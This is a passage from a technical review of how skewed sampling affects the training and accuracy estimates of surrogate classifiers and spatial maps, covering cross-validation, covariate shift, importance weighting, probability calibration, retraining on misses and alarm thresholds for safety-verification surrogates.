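The evaluation method can greatly change how accurate a map appears. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, cite a study of forest biomass in central Africa by Ploton and colleagues, in which the model appeared to explain from 53% to 14% of the variation, depending on the evaluation method. For a global map of the abundance of nematodes, a type of small worm, another study reported 46% with random cross-validation and 19% with a spatial version. Simulations with a known answer are useful because the gaps alone don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

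Ploton and colleagues took the lower figures as evidence that ordinary cross-validation had hidden poor models. Wadoux and colleagues agree that ordinary cross-validation is too optimistic for clustered data, but they reject spatial cross-validation as a remedy because they say it has no theoretical basis. Part of the disagreement is about what the test should measure. Estimating the average error of a finished map requires test locations that represent the whole map, while a test on distant locations may be better for checking whether a model will work in an unsampled region. Wadoux and colleagues object that studies which claim to validate the model often go on to report the accuracy of the map.

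De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022) found limits to ordinary cross-validation in a simulation using maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe (*Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*). They compared five sampling designs, from evenly spread to strongly clustered with large gaps, and drew about 5,000 training points 100 times for each. For the two unclustered designs, ordinary cross-validation came within 10% of the true error in nearly every sample. Spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in all of those samples.

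They also tried weighting test errors more heavily where sampling was sparse. This reduced the bias for moderately clustered samples, in which half of the points fell in a fifth of the map's zones, but a substantial bias remained when 90% of the points fell in a tenth of the zones. If the zones were equal in area, the density ratio in the second case would have been 9 in the crowded zones and about 0.11 elsewhere, an 81-fold difference. When large parts of the map had no data, most methods greatly underestimated the error. Spatial cross-validation came closest to the true error but was still biased, and de Bruin and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance how large its blocks should be.

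Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the Amazon simulation, with four arrangements of the training data and 100 repeats. They recommend splitting the data so that the distances between test and training points resemble those between the map's cells and the training points. This worked well for random, uneven and clustered samples. When the model had to predict an entirely new region, every form of cross-validation, including theirs, overestimated the model's accuracy. They agree with Wadoux and colleagues that an unbiased estimate requires a random sample of the whole area with known selection probabilities, and treat the other methods as substitutes when no such sample exists. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, also says that an accuracy assessment is valid because its test locations are selected at random.

 

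*From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* recommends stratified random sampling for general use. This method divides the map into zones and draws locations at random within each. The designer can sample some zones more heavily than others and correct for this with weights, because each location's chance of selection is known.

Skewed data can also make a map look less accurate than it is. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) found that standard cross-validation can overestimate the error of a map of nitrogen dioxide pollution in Germany, because the measurements don't represent the country evenly. Nobody knows the true pollution level everywhere, so the German data can't show which error estimate is right. Brenning and Suesse also ran simulations where the true values were known, using 200 measurements at a time and checking predictions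 at 10,000 grid points. They made the random variation four times as large on one side of the map as on the other, so the measured error depended on where the samples lay. Weighting the test errors to match the conditions across the map removed most of the bias, as long as the test data included all the relevant conditions.

### Experiments with a fixed surrogate

Cross-validation experiments retrain the model, so they are an imperfect guide to testing a finished surrogate. Pronzato and Rendas (2023), in *Validation of Machine Learning Prediction Models*, instead treat the model as a fixed black box and ask how to choose and weight the test points. They studied surrogates that reproduce their training data exactly.

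In one experiment, Pronzato and Rendas generated 500 random functions of a single variable, fitted a surrogate to 15 points of each and tested it at 15 more points placed in the gaps. The average squared error at the test points was usually too high an estimate of the surrogate's overall error, the bias that Fekhari and colleagues had warned of. Pronzato and Rendas then included the 15 training points, where the error is zero, which halved each estimate. The new estimates tended to be too low but were closer to the truth. In further experiments, they found that suitable weights mattered more than the exact positions of the test points.

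Their correction doesn't apply directly to the surrogates of Phan and colleagues, which give yes-or-no answers and may mislabel some of their own training states. The correction is most useful when the oracle is so slow that a tester can get only a few dozen labels. A tester whose simulator can label 10,000 states can draw them at random from the target distribution and take a simple average, without modeling where the surrogate's errors are likely to be.

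## How does a skewed training sample change what the surrogate learns?

A skewed training set can be harmless, because training aims to find a function, and the same function may be the best one under many different distributions. By contrast, a skewed test set estimates the wrong average, however many states it contains.

Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. The training states come from q, the user cares about the error under p, and the same rule links states to labels in both. The last condition holds when an oracle supplies the labels, because its label for a state doesn't depend on how the state was chosen.

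### When the skew does no lasting harm

If the oracle always gives the same label b(s) to the same state s, and the surrogate can represent b exactly, then b has zero loss at every state and minimizes the average loss under every q. If q also gives positive probability to every region that has positive probability under p, a surrogate with zero average loss under q also has zero average loss under p. With enough data and a training procedure that finds the minimum, a uniform sample and an enriched one therefore lead to the same result.

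Before that point, the density ratio w = q/p still limits how far the uniform error can exceed the error on the skewed sample, by the same bounds that apply to a skewed test. If the enriched pendulum set differs from a uniform one only in its class mix, the uniform error is at most 1.34 times the enriched error. For the hypothetical log of normal operation, with one positive state in a thousand, the uniform error is at most 125 times the error on the log.

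*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for statistical models with noisy outcomes. It assumes that the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which ignores the skew, then has an excess error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training samples, and no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The skew affects the size of the error through Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and target distributions. These matrices measure how precisely a sample determines each parameter. The trace is large when the target error depends on parameters that the training sample barely constrains.

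The theorem assumes a unique best set of parameters. A surrogate trained on noise-free labels may not have one, because a network that already separates the classes can usually lower its loss further by making its weights larger. The theorem is therefore only a guide here.

### Limited capacity and thin regions

When a surrogate is too simple to represent the oracle, the training distribution determines where its errors are largest. Suppose the oracle returns s² for a state s between 0 and 1, and the surrogate is a straight line. With uniform training states, the least-squares line is s − 1/6, which is wrong by 0.17 at either end. If the training states instead have density q(s) = 2s, the line becomes 1.2s − 0.3. Its error at s = 1 falls to 0.10, but its error at s = 0 rises to 0.30. The average squared error under a uniform distribution rises from 0.0056 to 0.0100, and more data from q would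 not reduce it.

A skewed sample can also change where a classifier makes errors. Training minimizes the average loss under the training distribution q, so a network that is too small to fit the curved edges of the pendulum's wedges will make its errors where q puts little probability. With extra positive states in the sample, it will tend to miss fewer positive states and raise more false alarms.

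Limited data can have a similar effect on a surrogate of any size. A uniform sample of 10,000 pendulum states contains about 1,250 positive ones, and the smaller enriched set contains 3,485. The log of normal operation would contain about ten, which is too few for the surrogate to learn where the wedges begin. If a region has no training states, the surrogate's output there doesn't affect the training loss, so its labels there depend on the design of the network and its random starting weights.

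### Scores read as probabilities

Most networks output a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold, usually 0.5, turns the score into a label. People often read the score as the probability that the state is positive. Strictly, this probability is always 0 or 1 because an exact state has a definite label, but a network with limited capacity and data can't distinguish every state near a border from its neighbours. If 30% of the training states in a small patch z are positive and the network can't tell them apart, the best score it can give them is 0.3.

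That percentage depends on the class mix of the training set. Let π be the share of positive states in the target distribution and π′ their share in the training set. Let g₁(z) be the chance that a positive state falls in the patch, and g₀(z) the chance that a negative one does. The odds that a state in the patch is positive are

target odds = πg₁(z) / ((1 − π)g₀(z)),

training odds = π′g₁(z) / ((1 − π′)g₀(z)).

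Dividing one by the other cancels g₁ and g₀. Since a well-trained score matches the training odds,

target odds = score odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π′/(1 − π′)].

For the pendulum, π is 12.5% and π′ is 34.85%, so the factor is 0.143/0.535 = 0.267. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which the factor reduces to 0.267, a probability of about 0.21. Enrichment therefore acts like a lower alarm threshold, because the surrogate raises an alarm once the probability that a uniformly drawn state is positive reaches about 21%. That probability exceeds one half only for scores above 0.79. A designer worried about missed positives may welcome the lower threshold, but it would be better to choose it deliberately.

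Only 47% of the quadcopter's training states were positive, compared with 72% of uniform draws. The same formula turns a score of 0.5 into a probability of about 0.74, so the surrogate would fail to flag some states that were more likely than not to be positive, which is a more dangerous error than the pendulum's. In both cases the effect is confined to states with intermediate scores, so a pendulum score of 0.999 still corresponds to a probability of 0.996.

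*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) gives the underlying reason in a medical setting. The odds ratio between two groups of patients is the same even if the sample contains too many sick people. For a disease that affects one person in a hundred, a score of 0.5 from a model trained on a sample in which half the people are sick corresponds to a probability of 1%. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) applies an equivalent correction to decision trees by adjusting the counts at each leaf. With the pendulum's figures, a leaf with ten positive and ten negative training states would be counted as having 2.7 positive and ten negative, which again gives 0.21.

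### When the odds correction fails

The cancellation works only if the training set and the target distribution have the same mix of states within each class. Discarding negative states at random meets this condition, but sampling around known positive states, as Phan and colleagues did, generally doesn't.

If the extra states fall on both sides of a wedge's edge in proportion to area, and the training set keeps the negative ones, a small patch on the edge has the same share of positive states as under uniform sampling. A score of 0.5 there then means a probability of 0.5, and correcting it to 0.21 would introduce an error. The correction to 0.21 applies to enrichment that picks states by class alone.

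*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested several ways of balancing a training set, using two kinds of tree ensemble on five public datasets. Liu measured calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bands and averaging the gap between the mean predicted probability and the actual share of positive cases. Discarding negative cases until the classes were equal raised this error from 0.052 to 0.186. SMOTE, which creates artificial positive cases between real ones, raised it only to 0.061. The usual classification measures changed only slightly or improved, so they barely reflected the loss of calibration.

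On the most unbalanced dataset, with 1.4% positive cases, discarding negatives until the classes were equal raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 cases, because a balanced random subsample of that size gave an error of 0.397. But both sets had equal classes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the changed class mix. A weak model trained on equal classes would score most cases near 0.5, so the changed mix may explain much of the error.

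Liu also found that the odds correction repaired the damage from discarding negatives but not the damage from SMOTE, whose artificial cases change the distribution within the positive class. Recalibrating with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities on held-out data, worked better for SMOTE and reduced the calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, are more cautious about using Platt scaling after discarding negatives. They show that it may be appropriate if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data. A developer with an oracle can at least recalibrate on fresh uniform draws, as long as these are not the test states.

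A skewed training sample may still be worthwhile because it can reduce the number of records needed. In a simulation by Tan and Heagerty in which 5% of patients had the condition, a classifier needed 3,000 randomly chosen records to reach an AUC of 0.85, but only 1,500 from an enriched sample. They warn that enrichment may leave the predicted probabilities poorly calibrated. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, cites earlier work in which models trained without balancing were calibrated as well as or better than models trained with it.

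### Importance-weighted training

Another way to correct for a skewed sample is to multiply each training state's loss by its importance weight, 1/w(s). Shimodaira analyzed this method in 2000. It relies on the identity

E_q[L/w] = ∫ q(s) (p(s)/q(s)) L(s) ds = E_p[L],

so for any fixed surrogate the weighted average loss has the right mean. The identity needs q to be above zero wherever p is. In the pendulum example, each positive state would have a weight of 0.36 and each negative state a weight of 1.34. In the straight-line example, weights of 1/(2s) would move the fitted line back towards s − 1/6 as the data grew.

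The disadvantage of weighting is higher variance, which depends on the squares of the weights. In the straight-line example, a state at s = 0.001 has a weight of 500, and the average squared weight is infinite. In a log of 10,000 normal pendulum states, ten positive states would each have a weight of 125 and together make up an eighth of the total, so a different set of ten could noticeably change what the surrogate learns.

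A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which turns a weight of 125 into about 11 if λ is 0.5. Zhang, Xie and Zhang analyzed this for linear models in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026). If the model can't represent the true relationship, a λ below 1 may leave some bias, while a larger λ makes the fit more sensitive to a few heavily weighted observations. If the model can represent it, every λ leads to the same answer as the sample grows, and the unweighted fit has the lowest expected error. Since people rarely know how far the model is from the truth, they fit models with a range of λ values and average them. In their simulations, this often predicted better than rules that choose a single λ.

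This agrees with the theory for unweighted training. Shimodaira showed that when the model is well specified, no weighted fit is better than the unweighted one as the sample grows, and Ge and colleagues extended this to other methods and to finite samples. They also proved that when the model is misspecified, weighting can be the best method in certain worst cases, provided that the weights are bounded. Weighting is therefore most useful for a surrogate too simple for its oracle, and less useful for a large network that fits the training states almost perfectly.

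### Why flexible networks may ignore the weights

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that for a very flexible network the weights may make almost no difference. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but the effect faded over 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed 78% of the time. (The first figure is based on majority votes of nine networks each, which probably raises it.)

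This follows from the usual classification loss, which is roughly e^(−m) once a state is on the correct side of the border by a margin m. Multiplying the loss by 125 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 125, or about 4.8. Once a network has separated the classes, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its outputs. This increases all the margins, so a fixed shift of 4.8 matters less and less. For linear networks, earlier theory had shown that the border ends up as far as possible from the nearest training points of both classes, so it depends on where the points are and not on their weights.

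Removing training images from one class, by contrast, had a lasting effect on the predictions, and weighting did not undo it. An enriched training set could do the same to a flexible surrogate, because it changes which states are near the border. L2 regularization, a penalty on large network weights, restored part of the effect of importance weighting by limiting how large the outputs could grow. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on L2 regularization, because the strength of the correction would then depend on an unrelated setting.

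Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later analyzed the fading effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their analysis also gives a bound on the error for new data, and this bound depends on the weights. Weights that have little effect on the final decision boundary can therefore still affect the theoretical bound on how well a network generalizes.

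*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that the weights had an effect early in training that then faded, and that L2 regularization preserved this effect but dropout didn't. The weights continued to affect a linear model trained on classes that no straight line could separate, as the theory of misspecified models predicts.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) trains a network to compress each input into a few numbers, then estimates the importance weights in that smaller space. Under certain conditions, the error bounds for neural networks then depend on the number of compressed variables instead of the number of original ones. The method had the highest mean accuracy of four variants across six datasets.

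The surrogates of Phan and colleagues fall between these cases. Their labels are noise-free, so a large enough network could separate the classes perfectly. But networks with three layers of ten neurons, trained for a few seconds on 20,000 states, may not achieve this, so importance weights might still affect what they learn.

### Unevenly sampled lattice designs

Pakala, Giera and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling for the Design of Optimal Lattice Structures using Tensor Completion*, studied surrogates that predict the stiffness of lattice materials. Their dataset had 270 designs, 54 for each of five types of repeating cell. To imitate an experimenter who prefers convenient designs, they trained on very different numbers of each type. In the most uneven experiment, they used 40, 21, 7, 6 and 3 designs of the five types.

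They compared standard methods with tensor completion, which arranges the designs in a table with one dimension for each design variable and fills in the missing entries from patterns shared along each dimension. It can therefore use data on common cell types to make predictions for rare ones. With uneven samples, tensor completion had an R² (the share of variation explained) about 5% higher than the standard methods. With uniform samples, a Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between designs, did better with less data. The harm from a skewed sample thus depended on each method's assumptions about designs that were rare in the training data.

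The study doesn't show how much the skew itself reduced accuracy, because the training sets also grew as they became more even, from 77 designs in the first experiment to 166 in the last. If Pakala and colleagues tested on all the remaining designs, as they did in one of their uniform experiments, the test sets were also skewed, but towards the cell types with the fewest training examples.

### Active sampling for equation solvers

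*Learning Where to Simulate* (Cesar, Dymchenko and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study of surrogates for partial differential equations, which describe fluids and chemical reactions, among other things. It changes the sampling distribution during training. A second network, the generator, learns which simulation settings are difficult for the surrogate and produces more of them. In the main experiments, about 70% of new simulations eventually came from the generator and the rest from uniform draws.

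This feedback can create what Cesar and colleagues call history bias. The generator learns from a store of recent simulations, and a region's share of the difficult cases in that store depends on both how difficult the region is and how often it was sampled. Suppose two regions are equally difficult, but the store holds nine times as many simulations from the first. A generator set to produce difficult settings would choose the first region nine times as often, and the resulting simulations would go back into the store. The bias is in how settings are sampled, and it can persist even after the surrogate predicts the first region accurately.

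To counter this, Cesar and colleagues train the generator with importance weights, which they estimate with a classifier trained to distinguish stored settings from uniform ones. In problems with many parameters, the classifier soon separated the two almost perfectly and the weights of the generated settings collapsed to zero, so the researchers had to restrain the classifier and cap the weights.

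They tested the correction on three one-dimensional equations. On the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, it reduced the surrogate's average error by a factor of 1.22 and its worst error by a factor of 1.2, although the results of different runs overlapped. On a variant of that equation, the worst error fell but the average barely changed. On the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves, the worst error was slightly higher with the correction.

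The larger experiments, with up to 308 parameters and 10,000 simulations per run, show where a surrogate's errors rise and fall when its training sample is skewed. The table gives one-step prediction errors, in units of 0.01, for the smallest network on the two-dimensional Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The trained generator produced the difficult test set.

| Test settings | Measure | Uniform training | Active sampling |
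|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Mean error | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Uniform | 99th percentile | 1.47 | 0.87 |
| Difficult | Mean error | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Difficult | 99th percentile | 2.34 | 1.22 |

On uniformly sampled settings, active sampling reduced the 99th-percentile error by 41% but raised the mean error by 19%. The median error rose by more than a third, so the surrogate became worse on typical cases and better on the hardest ones. The ranking by mean error depends on the test set, as it did for the two hypothetical pendulum surrogates. Each test set resembles the training distribution of one of the surrogates, so neither is neutral, as Cesar and colleagues acknowledge.

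They attribute the higher mean error to the network's limited capacity. Averaged over three equations, active sampling slightly lowered the mean error of the largest network, which had 184 million parameters (the smallest had 2.3 million). When they narrowed the range of settings for the smallest network, which made its task easier, active sampling lowered both the mean and the 99th-percentile error on the two equations they tried. Both results would be expected if a surrogate has to give up accuracy in some regions only when it can't fit them all.

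Another experiment seems to conflict with this explanation. When Cesar and colleagues trained single networks with active sampling, instead of averaging the predictions of two, the mean error was higher than with uniform training for every equation and network size. But their uniform results for the Navier–Stokes equations match those from the two-network averages to the last digit. They may therefore have compared single networks trained with active sampling to averages of two networks trained uniformly, which would put active sampling at a disadvantage.

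## What can be done in training when positive states are rare?

If one state in a thousand is positive, 20,000 uniform draws will contain only about 20 positive states, too few for a network to learn where the dangerous region begins. A developer can add positive states to the training set, retrain the surrogate on its mistakes, or leave the surrogate as it is and change the rule that turns its scores into alarms. Each remedy has a drawback, usually more false alarms or more calls to the oracle.

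### Extra draws around positive states

The simplest remedy is the adaptive sampling that Phan and colleagues used in 2017. They drew states uniformly and labeled each one by simulation. Whenever a state was positive, they drew n more states from a small region around it and labeled those too. They chose n for each system, aiming for similar numbers of positive and negative states.

Let π be the share of positive states among uniform draws. If all the extra states are positive, the share in the training set becomes

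π(1 + n)/(1 + πn).

For the pendulum, π is 0.125, so n = 6 would make the classes equal in size. The actual training sets were 34.85% and 40.8% positive, which corresponds to n ≈ 3 and n ≈ 4, or somewhat more if some of the neighbours were negative.

This method works on a black-box system because it needs only a procedure that labels states. But it can only add states in regions that uniform draws have already reached. If π were 0.001, equal classes would require n = 998. A training set of 10,000 states would then come from about 5,000 uniform draws, which would include five positive states on average. Nearly all the positive training states would therefore lie in about five small clusters. All 5,000 draws would have a 61% chance of missing a separate pocket of positive states that filled one ten-thousandth of the state space.

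### Running the system backwards

In 2018, Phan and colleagues avoided this problem by generating positive states from unsafe ones. They drew unsafe states uniformly from U and simulated the system backwards from each one for up to the time bound T. Every state on a backward run leads forward to the unsafe state where the run began, so it is positive unless it is itself unsafe, and the oracle doesn't need to label it. For the negative half of their balanced training set, they drew states uniformly and kept those the oracle labelled negative.

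A backward simulation needs a reversed version of the system. For continuous motion, this only requires changing the sign of every rate of change. The pendulum's equations become θ′ = −ω and ω′ = 2ω + θ. In the forward system, a pole that starts at θ = 0.55 with ω = 1.0 reaches its greatest lean, 46.6 degrees, after 0.65 time units. If the reversed system starts at that lean with zero velocity, it reaches θ = 0.55 and ω = 1.0, a positive state, after the same 0.65 time units.

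Sudden jumps between modes are harder to reverse. Each jump has a guard, the condition under which it can happen, and a reset, which changes the variables. The reversed jump goes from the later mode to the earlier one. Its guard is the set of states that the original reset can produce, and its reset undoes the original reset. If several earlier states lead to the same later state, the reversed system may go to any of them. In the neuron model, for example, a jump sets the voltage to −65 once it reaches 30 or more, so the later state doesn't determine the voltage before the jump. A deterministic system can therefore have a reverse with many possible paths, and the simulator picks among the available transitions at random. Phan and colleagues proved that every run of the reversed system is a run of the original in the opposite direction.

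Reversal is impractical if a reset is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. It also requires the system's equations, which a developer with only a black-box simulator won't have. Reversing a stable system can also amplify rounding errors. The controlled pendulum settles down when it runs forward, so differences between backward runs, including those caused by rounding, grow by a factor of about 150 or more over its time bound of 5.

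The density of the resulting positive states depends on how trajectories flow back from U, so these states are not uniform draws from the positive region. This makes the odds correction for a changed class mix unreliable, as it is for adaptive sampling.

The negative states in a balanced test set are still drawn uniformly, so the false-alarm rate can be compared with that of a uniform test. According to the 2018 results, a support vector machine trained on uniform pendulum states raised 16 false alarms on about 8,750 negative states, or 0.18%. After balanced training it raised 63 on about 5,000, or 1.26%. It missed no positive states in either test, so on these figures balancing increased the false-alarm rate sevenfold with no visible benefit. But the conflict with the 2017 paper suggests that the uniform results may have swapped misses and false alarms. If so, the 16 mistakes were misses,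 and balanced training removed them.

### Sampling near the border

Most of a surrogate's mistakes lie close to the border between positive and negative states, so a developer may want more training states there from both classes. In 2017, Phan and colleagues listed several ways to find such states but left them for future work. One is robustness-guided sampling, which replaces the yes-or-no label with a measure of how far a trajectory stays from failure. For the pendulum, this could be 45 degrees minus the pole's greatest lean. With ω = 1.0, a pole that starts at θ = 0.5 has a robustness of 0.9 degrees, and one that starts at θ = 0.55 has a robustness of −1.6 degrees.

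Border states have a robustness close to zero. Once a developer has one state on each side, they can find the border between them with a few simulations by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half in which robustness changes sign. For these two pendulum states, ten simulations would locate the border, near θ = 0.518, to within 0.00005 radians. The search needs a positive state to start from, so it doesn't solve the problem of rare positive states by itself.

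Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, trained a network on a mixture of border and uniform samples. The network steers a simulated car around obstacles rather than predicting failure as a surrogate does, but the sampling problem is similar. They first planned a route, then worked back from the target to compute a backward reachable set for each time step. Each set contains states from which some permitted control could bring the car safely into the next set despite disturbances. States near the border of a set are furthest from the planned route, so the car is harder to steer from them.

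For each step, Xu and colleagues drew 40 points uniformly and 60 near the boundary, then split them at random into 70 for training and 30 for validation. They tested the finished controllers on 1,000 uniformly drawn starting states for each of three routes, and all 3,000 simulated cars avoided the obstacles and reached the target. Because the test states were drawn uniformly, the extra boundary points in training don't distort the measured success rate. However, the researchers don't compare this mixture with purely uniform training, so their results don't show how much the boundary points helped.

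Their description of uniform sampling could also mislead anyone who copies the method. Each reachable set is a zonotope, a shape made by applying a linear map to a cube. They describe drawing points uniformly from the cube and mapping them into the set. When the cube has more dimensions than the state, the mapped points tend to gather near the centre and so are not uniform, just as the total of two dice is more often 7 than 2.

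### Retraining on misses

Another approach is to train a surrogate, find positive states that it labels negative (misses), and use them to adjust its weights. In 2017, Phan and colleagues searched 10,000 new uniform draws for misses in each round. For one neuron network, nine rounds produced 31 misses and required about 90,000 oracle labels, more than four times as many as the original training set had.

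They then compared the networks on an independent set of 10,000 uniform draws:

| Neuron network | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 13 | 9 | 99.78% |
| After retraining | 0 | 71 | 99.29% |

Retraining removed all 13 misses but added 62 false alarms, almost five for each miss removed. This is expected because every state used for retraining was positive. Retraining raised the scores around those states, and the set had no negative states to lower them again. The region that the network labeled positive grew to cover the earlier misses and some nearby negative states.

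On the pendulum, retraining made the surrogate worse. The network had no misses in six of the ten sets generated for retraining, and Phan and colleagues reported none on the original test set. Retraining therefore could not reduce misses on the test set and only added false alarms.

Uniform draws become an inefficient way to find misses once few remain. In 2018, Phan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates in a population of states. For a state s with score F(s) and correct label b(s), it tried to minimize

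1/(8(F(s) − b(s))²).

A positive state with a score of 0.9 has a value of 12.5, while one with a score of 0.1 has a value of 0.15, so the algorithm favours states that the surrogate gets badly wrong. It also finds false alarms, but Phan and colleagues kept only the misses for retraining. This search also uses the oracle, because each candidate needs a correct label.

For the neuron, the quadcopter and the helicopter, the search went from finding hundreds or thousands of misses to finding none within five to ten rounds. The measured miss rates also fell to zero, while false alarms rose slightly. On the powertrain, the search continued to find about 70 misses per round. After 150 rounds, the overall miss rate had only fallen from 0.33% to 0.15%, while false alarms had risen from 0.48% to 2.89% of all test states, or about 13 extra false alarms for each miss removed.

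In their 2023 tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues describe an alternative by Yel and others, who used neural network verification methods to find regions where a surrogate might miss positive states. According to the tutorial, the underlying algorithm supports only deterministic networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activation functions.

### The 2018 convergence theorem

The 2018 paper by Phan and colleagues includes a theorem stating that repeated retraining eventually removes every miss, with probability as close to 1 as desired. It assumes that:

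- After each round, the surrogate labels every positive training state correctly, and its false-alarm rate on the training states is no higher than on new states.
- The search always finds a miss if one exists.

The proof uses a bound by Vapnik on how far a model's error on new data can exceed its training error. With probability at least 1 − η,

new error ≤ training error + √((D(ln(2m/D) + 1) − ln(η/4))/m),

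where m is the number of training states and D, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the model is. The error is the sum of the overall miss rate and the false-alarm rate, here measured as a share of all states. Under the first assumption, the surrogate has no misses on its training states, and its false-alarm rate on them is no higher than on new ones. The new error therefore exceeds the training error by at least the miss rate on new states, so that miss rate is at most the square-root term. As retraining adds more states, m grows and that term approaches zero.

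But Vapnik's bound requires all the training states to be drawn independently from the distribution on which the error is measured. The added misses come from a search that depends on the current surrogate, so the bound doesn't apply. The theorem is false as stated, not just unproven.

For example, suppose states are numbers between 0 and 1, and those from 0.5 upwards are positive. The surrogate labels a state positive if it is at least as large as the smallest positive state in the training set, which is initially 0.7. The search finds a miss at 0.65, then at 0.625, then at 0.6125, halving its step each time. Both assumptions hold, because the surrogate always labels its positive training states correctly and never raises a false alarm, and the search finds a miss in every round. Yet the smallest positive training state never falls below 0.6, so the surrogate always misses the states between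 0.5 and 0.6, and the overall miss rate never falls below 10%.

A search that drew misses uniformly at random would do better in this example, because each draw would remove half of the remaining gap on average. The miss rate would then approach zero, but some misses would remain after any finite number of rounds. The proof treats a miss rate that approaches zero as equivalent to having no misses left.

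The assumption about the search is also very strong. If the search never overlooked a miss, then finding none would in effect prove that every state the surrogate labels negative is negative. Proving that means verifying the whole state space, and for hybrid systems in general no algorithm can solve even the underlying reachability problem. A genetic algorithm can stop finding misses because it is searching the wrong parts of the state space. The first assumption may fail too, since a small network may not be able to fit all the added states, which could explain why results on the powertrain improved so slowly.

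Even with independent draws, the bound would give little information about a realistic surrogate. The two-variable networks have 261 weights and biases. If D were also 261, an illustrative guess, the square-root term would be about 28 percentage points for 20,000 training states and 5 points for a million. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are too conservative to be useful in practice and that the bounds' assumptions may be difficult to guarantee. The evidence for retraining therefore comes from the experiments in the 2018 paper, where retraining worked well on three of the four systems.

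### Lowering the alarm threshold

A developer can also reduce misses without retraining by lowering the alarm threshold below the usual 0.5. In both papers, Phan and colleagues tested this on 10,000 states per system. The table converts their results to counts. Extra false alarms equal the increase in total mistakes plus the number of misses removed.

| System and paper | Threshold | Misses before and after | Extra false alarms |
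|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, 2017 | 0.37 | 9 → 6 | 10 |
| Neuron, 2017 | 0.28 | 9 → 3 | up to 16 |
| Neuron, 2018 | 0.06 | 10 → 0 | 47 |
| Quadcopter, 2017 | 0.34 | 7 → 3 | 5 |
| Quadcopter, 2017 | 0.05 | 7 → 0 | up to 57 |
| Quadcopter, 2018 | 0.16 | 4 → 0 | 16 |
| Powertrain, 2018 | 0.34 | 33 → 21 | about 22 |

Removing the first few misses adds few false alarms, but removing the last ones can add many. For the neuron, lowering the threshold to 0.06 added 4.7 false alarms per miss removed, almost the same as retraining did in 2017. For the powertrain, lowering the threshold added about two false alarms per miss removed, compared with 13 for retraining, although retraining removed more misses. A developer should therefore try lowering the threshold before running 150 rounds of search and retraining.

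The best threshold depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. Suppose a miss is c times as costly as a false alarm, and a score of p really means that the state is positive with probability p. Staying silent then has an expected cost of cp, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p. An alarm is worthwhile when p is above

1/(1 + c).

A threshold of 0.34 is right if a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm, and 0.05 is right if a miss is 19 times as bad. If a miss could lead to a crash, even 0.05 may be too high. Adding positive states to the training set can raise the scores, so a developer who also lowers the threshold may be correcting for rare positive states twice.

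Lowering the threshold doesn't help detect positive states that score close to zero. On the pendulum, the miss rate in the 2017 study stayed the same for every threshold from 0.02 to 0.5, so lowering it could only add false alarms. The same would apply to an isolated pocket of positive states missing from the training set, because the network might give all of them very low scores.

### Rejecting uncertain predictions

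A second classifier can also be added to reject the surrogate's unreliable predictions, as in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021). The system could then call the slow oracle if there is time, or switch to a safe mode. On six hybrid systems, the method rejected almost all of the wrong predictions. A frequentist version consistently outperformed a Bayesian one, which also needed careful tuning for each problem.

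In a related 2021 study of partial observability, Cairoli and colleagues explain how the frequentist method works. It uses a calibration set of labeled states that were not used to train the surrogate. For a new state, each of the two possible labels gets a strangeness value, equal to 1 minus the surrogate's score for that label. The method then finds, for each label, roughly what share of calibration states had a correct label at least that strange. The larger share is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the smaller share is its confidence.

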